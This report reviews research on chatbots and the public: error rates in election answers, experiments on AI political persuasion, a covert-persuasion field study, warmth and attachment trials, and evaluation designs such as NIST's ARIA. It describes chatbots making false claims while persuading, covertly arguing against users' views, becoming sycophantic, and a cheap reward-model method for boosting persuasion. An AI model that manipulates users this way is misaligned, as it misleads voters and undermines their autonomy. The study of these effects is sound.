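|---|---|---|---|
| Bot Mutiny | Answers on how, when and where to vote | Outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9% |
| | | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| The Next Web | Answers to prompts about the news, August 2025 | Repeating a false claim | 35% |
| Wilkins | 3,000 voter guides | Wrong basic information | Up to 48% |
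| Anchor Change | More than 12,500 answers from four chatbots | A factual error, a partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet | About 90% |

Most of the range comes from what the testers asked and what they counted. An answer with no factual errors could still fail Forum AI's test because of its tone or one of its sources. The chatbots also differed greatly. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's findings.

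These tests don't contradict AISI's trials, because a chatbot could be wrong one time in seven and still leave its users knowing more. But an average knowledge score is a poor measure of the harm such errors can do. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Someone who had learned a lot about climate policy could still lose their vote by relying on that answer.

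The tests don't include a comparison with what voters would have found by other means. Researchers could make this comparison in a trial by asking people to find their own registration deadline with either a chatbot or a search engine, then checking their answers against official records.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

AISI researchers and their colleagues also measured how far a chatbot can change political opinions when instructed to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults recruited through Prolific, covering 19 models and 707 political issues.

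Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for a set position, and rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The team compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Averaged across conditions, the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points.

The team wanted to know what makes a model more persuasive. Possible factors included scale (the computing power used to train the model) and post-training (later adjustments that shape how it behaves).

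| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power | +1.59 | Rose with scale among models with the same post-training |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, of similar scale but with different post-training | +3.50 | Share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 points |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.32 | Fell by 2.2 points |
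| Instruction to rely on facts and evidence | +2.29 | Fell from 78% to 62% in the newer GPT-4o |

The effect of scale is logarithmic, so a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only about 3.2 points, less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point on average.

The reply-picking software was a reward model, which the team trained on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's model or its safeguards.

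Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, but the extra claims were less reliable. The team estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points. Multiplying the number of claims in a conversation by the share that were inaccurate gives

Average condition: 5.6 × 16.0% ≈ 0.9 inaccurate claims

Most persuasive conditions: 22.1 × 29.7% ≈ 6.6 inaccurate claims

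The false claims don't seem to be why the chatbots were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Chatbots may make false claims because they have to keep producing evidence and run out of good evidence. A version of GPT-4o judged the accuracy of the claims, including those made by GPT-4o, but its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (r = 0.84).

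### Why both results can hold

AISI's trials found that chatbots inform people about as well as search does. The *Science* experiments found that chatbots can change people's minds and make many false claims while doing so. The chatbots had different instructions. The model answered people's questions in the first trial, but in the persuasion experiments it argued for one side of an issue whether or not the user wanted to hear it.

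The studies also measured different outcomes and used different comparisons. Luettgau and colleagues measured belief in specific facts and compared chatbots with search engines, which also supply information. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions about policy and compared persuasion with no persuasion.

A chatbot can also inform and persuade in the same conversation. Someone who hears five accurate arguments for a higher fuel tax, and none against it, will know more about fuel taxes and probably like them better. In AISI's first trial, researching a topic improved people's knowledge and moved them towards progressive views, by about the same amount with chatbots as with search. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which accurate AI-written history summaries, produced in reply to neutral questions, shifted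 readers' opinions. Better scores on a knowledge test therefore don't rule out political influence.

### Persuasion outside paid experiments

The persuasion experiments may greatly overstate what chatbots do in ordinary life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Participants in an experiment are paid to discuss a subject they didn't choose, while in ordinary life people can close the app, and those most willing to discuss politics tend to have the firmest opinions. People also hear from the other side, and the effect of a conversation may fade before they vote. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful saving for a campaign but not a dramatic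 change.

Velez and colleagues tested the argument in a field experiment during the summer of 2026. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did this for eight weeks, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used the normal chatbot throughout and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

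The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have changed about 1% of participants' votes and the open conversation about 21%.

Rarity explains only part of the tenfold gap. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a mention, even after the team added features to encourage talk about the economy. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on those it reached is

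0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is twice the overall effect but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention in a chat about something else is a weaker message than a sustained argument. The comparison also favours the open conversation because the team measured its effect straight away, while the effects of some covert mentions had weeks to fade.

Participants in the covert persuasion group were more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might change more minds, but it would probably also lose more users and be easier to catch. The experiment tested a deliberately restrained chatbot on one issue, so it doesn't set an upper limit on what a determined company could do.

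The main reply to the sceptics is that chatbots can change what people do as well as what they tell researchers. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults whether they would sign real petitions. Signing meant giving their name and email address on a separate website. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

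In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, talking to Claude raised the average donation by 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7p.

These results make it unlikely that participants were only being polite to the researchers. The objection about attention still stands, because the participants were again paid to take part. The results also cast doubt on whether opinion change predicts behaviour, since the chatbot versions that changed opinions most in the petition studies were not the ones that won the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so a campaign might gain more by using chatbots to get its supporters to vote than to convert its opponents.

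Persuasion fades over time. In the *Science* study, about 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the work that included the Save the Children trial, AI's effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after about 10 months, and people who had talked to the chatbot were no more generous when they got a new chance to donate four and a half months later. But donations and votes made before the effect fades still count. Fading therefore offers more protection against persuasion months before an election than in the last days of a campaign, when people ask chatbots about elections most.

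Competing messages could matter more. The experiments presented only one side, but rival campaigns with similar chatbots might largely cancel each other out. Researchers could test this by having people talk to a chatbot from each side, in random order. The effects are less likely to cancel out in a judicial race with little publicity, where a voter may hear only from the chatbot.

None of these studies measured real votes. A campaign could offer a chatbot conversation to a random selection of registered voters, then use US voter records to compare turnout between everyone who received the offer and those who didn't. The result would include people who ignored the offer, so it would reflect how hard it is to get voters' attention. The records show who voted but not for whom, so researchers would still have to ask people which candidate they chose.

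## From model scores to population estimates

None of the studies so far followed every step from what a chatbot does to its effects across a population. To get a figure for a country, researchers have to combine results from different people and different chatbots, which takes only easy arithmetic but adds an assumption each time.

### Placing released models on the trial's scale

At AISI, Kirk and colleagues made one of these links by scoring released models and their trial chatbot on the same rubric. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28 in the trial (95% interval 0.22 to 0.39). Attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5.

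The interval excludes 0.5, and its lower end is closer to the unaltered model at 0. The typical 2025 chatbot was therefore probably on the rising part of the curve, with room to become more attachment-forming. It may not have stayed there for long. In a separate check, raising the dose by 1 added about 2.39 points to the rubric score, while released models were gaining 0.95 points a year:

Change in dose per year: 0.95 / 2.39 ≈ 0.40

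Time to reach the peak: (0.50 − 0.28) / 0.40 ≈ 0.55 years, or about seven months

If the trend continued, the typical model would have passed the peak during 2026, after which more warmth might have reduced attachment. This is only an extrapolation, because the team tested no models from 2026.

The mapping also assumes that chatbots with equal rubric scores have equal effects on people. There are several reasons to doubt this:

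- One chatbot could earn its score by telling jokes and another by saying that it missed the user.
- The trial chatbot became more sycophantic as it became warmer. A company could train a model to be just as warm but less flattering.
- The trial used Llama-3.1-70B, which is far smaller than the leading models. A more capable chatbot might be better at comforting people, or so useful that they see it mainly as a tool.
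- The trial chatbot largely resisted requests to change its manner. People can ask an ordinary chatbot to act like a close friend, so the dose they receive may be much higher than its first reply suggests.

A trial could test this assumption. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of four commercial chatbots, or to the trial chatbot at one of four matching doses. If the score captures what affects attachment, the two chatbots in each matched pair should produce similar levels of it. Paying 400 people in each of the eight groups for five hours, at AISI's rate of £12 an hour, would cost about £192,000, excluding bonuses and staff. AISI or a well-funded university could run the trial.

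### A worked example for the UK

The mapping places chatbots on the trial's scale, but a population figure also requires a number of users and a difference in risk. The number of UK adults can be estimated from official figures. The Office for National Statistics' *Provisional population estimate for the UK* (2026) gives a total population of 69.5 million in mid-2025. Black Country Radio's *New official projections reveal year UK population will hit record 71 million* reports an official figure of 12.6 million children under 16 a year earlier. If 16- and 17-year-olds are about as numerous as younger children of each age, they number roughly 1.6 million, which leaves about 55 million adults.

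In AISI's survey, 4% of adults used AI for emotional purposes every day. In its trial, the number needed to harm was 11 for the profile of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Together these give

55,000,000 × 0.04 / 11 = 200,000

That is 200,000 more people with the profile than there would be if all 2.2 million daily users had spent a month discussing politics with a cold chatbot. This figure is an illustration rather than an estimate, and AISI has not published it. AISI warns that its evaluations do not capture everything that determines real-world impact.

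### Which assumptions matter most

The inputs are multiplied, so halving any one, or doubling the number needed to harm, halves the result. The input that could be wrong by the largest proportion therefore matters most.

| Change to the calculation | Extra people with the profile |
|---|---|
| None | 200,000 |
| Half as many daily users (2%) | 100,000 |
| Everyone who uses AI emotionally at least weekly (12%) | 600,000 |
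| Number needed to harm of 23 | 96,000 |
| Typical 2025 model compared with the unaltered trial model | 18,000 |
| Daily use compared with no chatbot at all | 500,000 |
| Choosing one's own chatbot doubles the difference in risk (invented) | 400,000 |
| Choosing one's own chatbot halves the difference in risk (invented) | 100,000 |

AISI's 4% may well be too high, because it comes from people who were signing up for a month of chatbot conversations. Chance error matters less, since it would only move the population estimate to somewhere between about 155,000 and 245,000. Including weekly users triples the estimate, but the trial's results fit daily users best because its participants talked to their chatbot every weekday.

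The number needed to harm of 11 doesn't fit most real choices, because someone looking for comfort is unlikely to be choosing between a warm chatbot and a political debate with a cold one. If the alternative is a colder chatbot, 23 is more suitable.

Both numbers are also uncertain. The p-values that Kirk and colleagues report imply a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 15 percentage points for the difference in risk behind the 11, which would give 66,000 to 330,000 people. The interval for the comparison between warm and cold chatbots is about 0 to 9 points, so the true effect of warmth on this profile could be close to zero.

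Even 23 describes a bigger change than most companies would make. The warm doses averaged 0.75 and the cold doses −0.75, a gap of 1.5. Cooling the median 2025 model from 0.28 to 0 covers less than a fifth of that gap. If risk rises in a straight line with dose, the difference is

(1 / 23) × (0.28 / 1.5) ≈ 0.0081, or 0.8 percentage points

and 0.8% of 2.2 million is about 18,000 people. The straight line is a crude assumption, since attachment rose and then fell as the dose increased.

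Using no chatbot as the comparison raises the estimate. The profile consists of changes in how people rate a chatbot, so nobody without one can have it. Every daily user with the profile would then count as an extra case, and applying the trial's overall share of 23% gives about 500,000 cases. The choice of comparison therefore changes the estimate from 18,000 to 500,000, far more than any plausible error in the survey would.

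The effect of choosing one's own chatbot is the hardest to judge. People who choose a companion may grow more attached to it than people assigned one. But they can also leave when they stop enjoying it, which would remove some people with the profile from the daily users. AISI's trial had too few daily users to settle this. About 81 people reported daily emotional use when they signed up, and random assignment would have put about 16 of them in emotional conversations with a warm chatbot.

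None of these totals is a count of people who became ill, because the profile is not a diagnosis. The trial's measure of emotional health is more relevant to clinical harm. The estimated effect of warmth on that measure was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.05.

An effect within that interval could still change the outcome for a substantial number of people. Suppose that 10% (an invented figure) of the 2.2 million daily users are above a threshold for depression, and that scores follow a bell curve. Worsening everyone's score by 0.05 standard deviations would raise the share to about 10.9%, or 20,000 more people. An improvement of the same size would mean almost as many fewer, and a trial of 2,000 people is too small to distinguish the two.

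### Testing the same application three ways

Some study designs need fewer links between separate sources of data. In its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, the US standards agency NIST tests the same application in three ways. Model testing uses fixed prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary task and then answer questions about it.

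*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were planning a trip, planning a meal and discussing a television series without spoilers. NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application would not do its job properly.

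| Type of test | Trip planner | TV series | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

The columns cover different applications and tasks, so NIST advises against comparing them. Within each column, model testing poorly predicted the field testing results. The meal planner looked much worse in model testing than in ordinary use, while the other two applications looked better.

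*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers three possible explanations for the meal planner's scores. Users may have missed problems that trained annotators noticed, the application may have handled scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may have been unlike real requests. The first can't explain the whole gap between model testing and field testing, because annotators also read the field-test conversations. They scored the application's basic functioning at 9.00 in model testing and 1.88 in field testing. Some of that difference could come from the small model-testing sample and from NIST's use of medians instead of means to summarise the field tests.

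The pilot by Greenberg and colleagues had 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, too few for us to learn much about the public. Even if none of 19 people has a problem, it could still affect about 15% of users. None of the tasks involved companionship, and the questionnaire asked people whether they were likely to cook the recommended meal, not whether they later did.

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious version, in which hundreds or thousands of randomly assigned people would use an application repeatedly over days or weeks while researchers collected surveys and usage logs. To study emotional reliance, researchers could give some people a warm version of a chatbot and others a neutral one, then run the usual model tests on both versions. They could then see directly whether a difference in test scores corresponds to a difference in users' emotional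 reliance.

This kind of testing is slow and expensive. It needs a secure platform, ethical review, and staff who can work with both software and human participants. Schwartz and colleagues propose shared testing hubs that bring together universities, companies and civil society, with independent organisations running the tests. They also caution that testing even thousands of people does not automatically show how AI affects society. After a field test, researchers would still need a good survey to estimate how many people use the chatbot the way the participants did.

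NIST has since concentrated on helping others run such evaluations. In August 2026 it released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a four-stage method for designing tests to suit an organisation's needs, and took comments until 6 October. In September it published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. ARIA does not certify products, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. People outside government are developing similar methods. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, uses a framework called CIRCLE to plan field tests and red teaming in the settings where organisations deploy AI.

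### Surveys timed to model releases

A government could ask the same questions before and after each major model release, and run the same model tests on each new version. Over a dozen releases, researchers could see whether distress at losing access tends to rise when chatbots become warmer. For each release, users of a chatbot that had not changed that month would be the comparison group.

AISI plans to develop risk indicators and data collection methods that track how risks change as AI spreads, and these surveys would fit that work. They would have to be frequent. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model three times between May and August 2026, and an annual survey would not have distinguished between those changes.

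The surveys would also have to be large. With 2,000 new respondents each time, a survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in daily emotional use from 4% to about 6%. With 20,000, it would have the same chance of detecting a rise to about 4.6%. Paying 20,000 people £12 an hour for a ten-minute questionnaire would cost £40,000 each time, excluding recruitment and staff costs. Questioning the same people repeatedly would reduce the number needed, but recruiting a probability sample would cost more per person.

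AISI, a national statistics office or a polling organisation could do this without a company's help. But a new model often arrives with publicity and other new features. If people became more attached to ChatGPT after a release, the cause might be a new voice or a lower price rather than the model itself.

### Surveys linked to logs

The UK calculation also assumes that every daily user experienced the same warmth as people in the trial. Researchers could avoid this assumption by linking each person's survey answers to their conversations. They could then measure how the chatbot behaved towards each person and compare that with the person's loneliness or distress. OpenAI did a limited version of this when it linked survey answers to labelled conversations for about 400 ChatGPT users.

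The main cost is finding enough people who will share. In the study of Replika and Character.AI histories by Nguyen and colleagues, only about 43% of the users surveyed donated more than screenshots. If 4% of adults use AI emotionally every day and 43% of those donate usable histories, a study that wanted 500 of them would need to screen

500 / (0.04 × 0.43) ≈ 29,000 people

A one-minute screening question at £12 an hour would cost about £5,800. Storing and analysing intimate conversations safely would probably cost much more. Companies could do the linking most cheaply, but a university could do it with histories that users download themselves. The university would not need a company's permission to publish.

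The donors would still have chosen both their chatbot and how to use it. A lonely person may get warmer replies by writing about loneliness, so a link between warmth and distress in these records would not show which caused the other. Repeating the survey every few weeks would help show which came first, but it would not rule out a separate cause, such as a breakup, that changed both the replies and the person's distress.

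### Staggered product changes

Companies can deal with that problem when they change a chatbot. A company could divide users into four groups at random and switch one group to the new version every two weeks. For six weeks, some people would have the new version while others kept the old one. The users would have chosen the chatbot themselves, and the company would be testing a change it actually intended to make. This avoids the rubric, the assigned chatbot and the artificial comparison, which are three of the weakest steps in the UK calculation.

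Such an experiment would also be large enough to study rare outcomes. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show heightened emotional attachment in a given week. With a million users on each version, a company would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from that rate to about 0.165%. Classifier errors would matter less than they do in a prevalence estimate, because both groups would include wrongly flagged users and the errors would largely cancel out. The classifier should read only the users' messages, because a warmer chatbot's replies could otherwise trigger it even if the users hadn't changed.

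A staggered release costs little to run. Its main drawbacks are the delay for some users, the work of obtaining proper consent, and the risk to the company of publishing an embarrassing result. The comparison also ends when the last group switches, so measuring effects that take a year to appear would require a group that kept the old version for longer.

Only the company can assign the versions, but it could give independent researchers the random schedule and let them survey consenting users in each group about sleep, friends and family, which the company's logs don't record.
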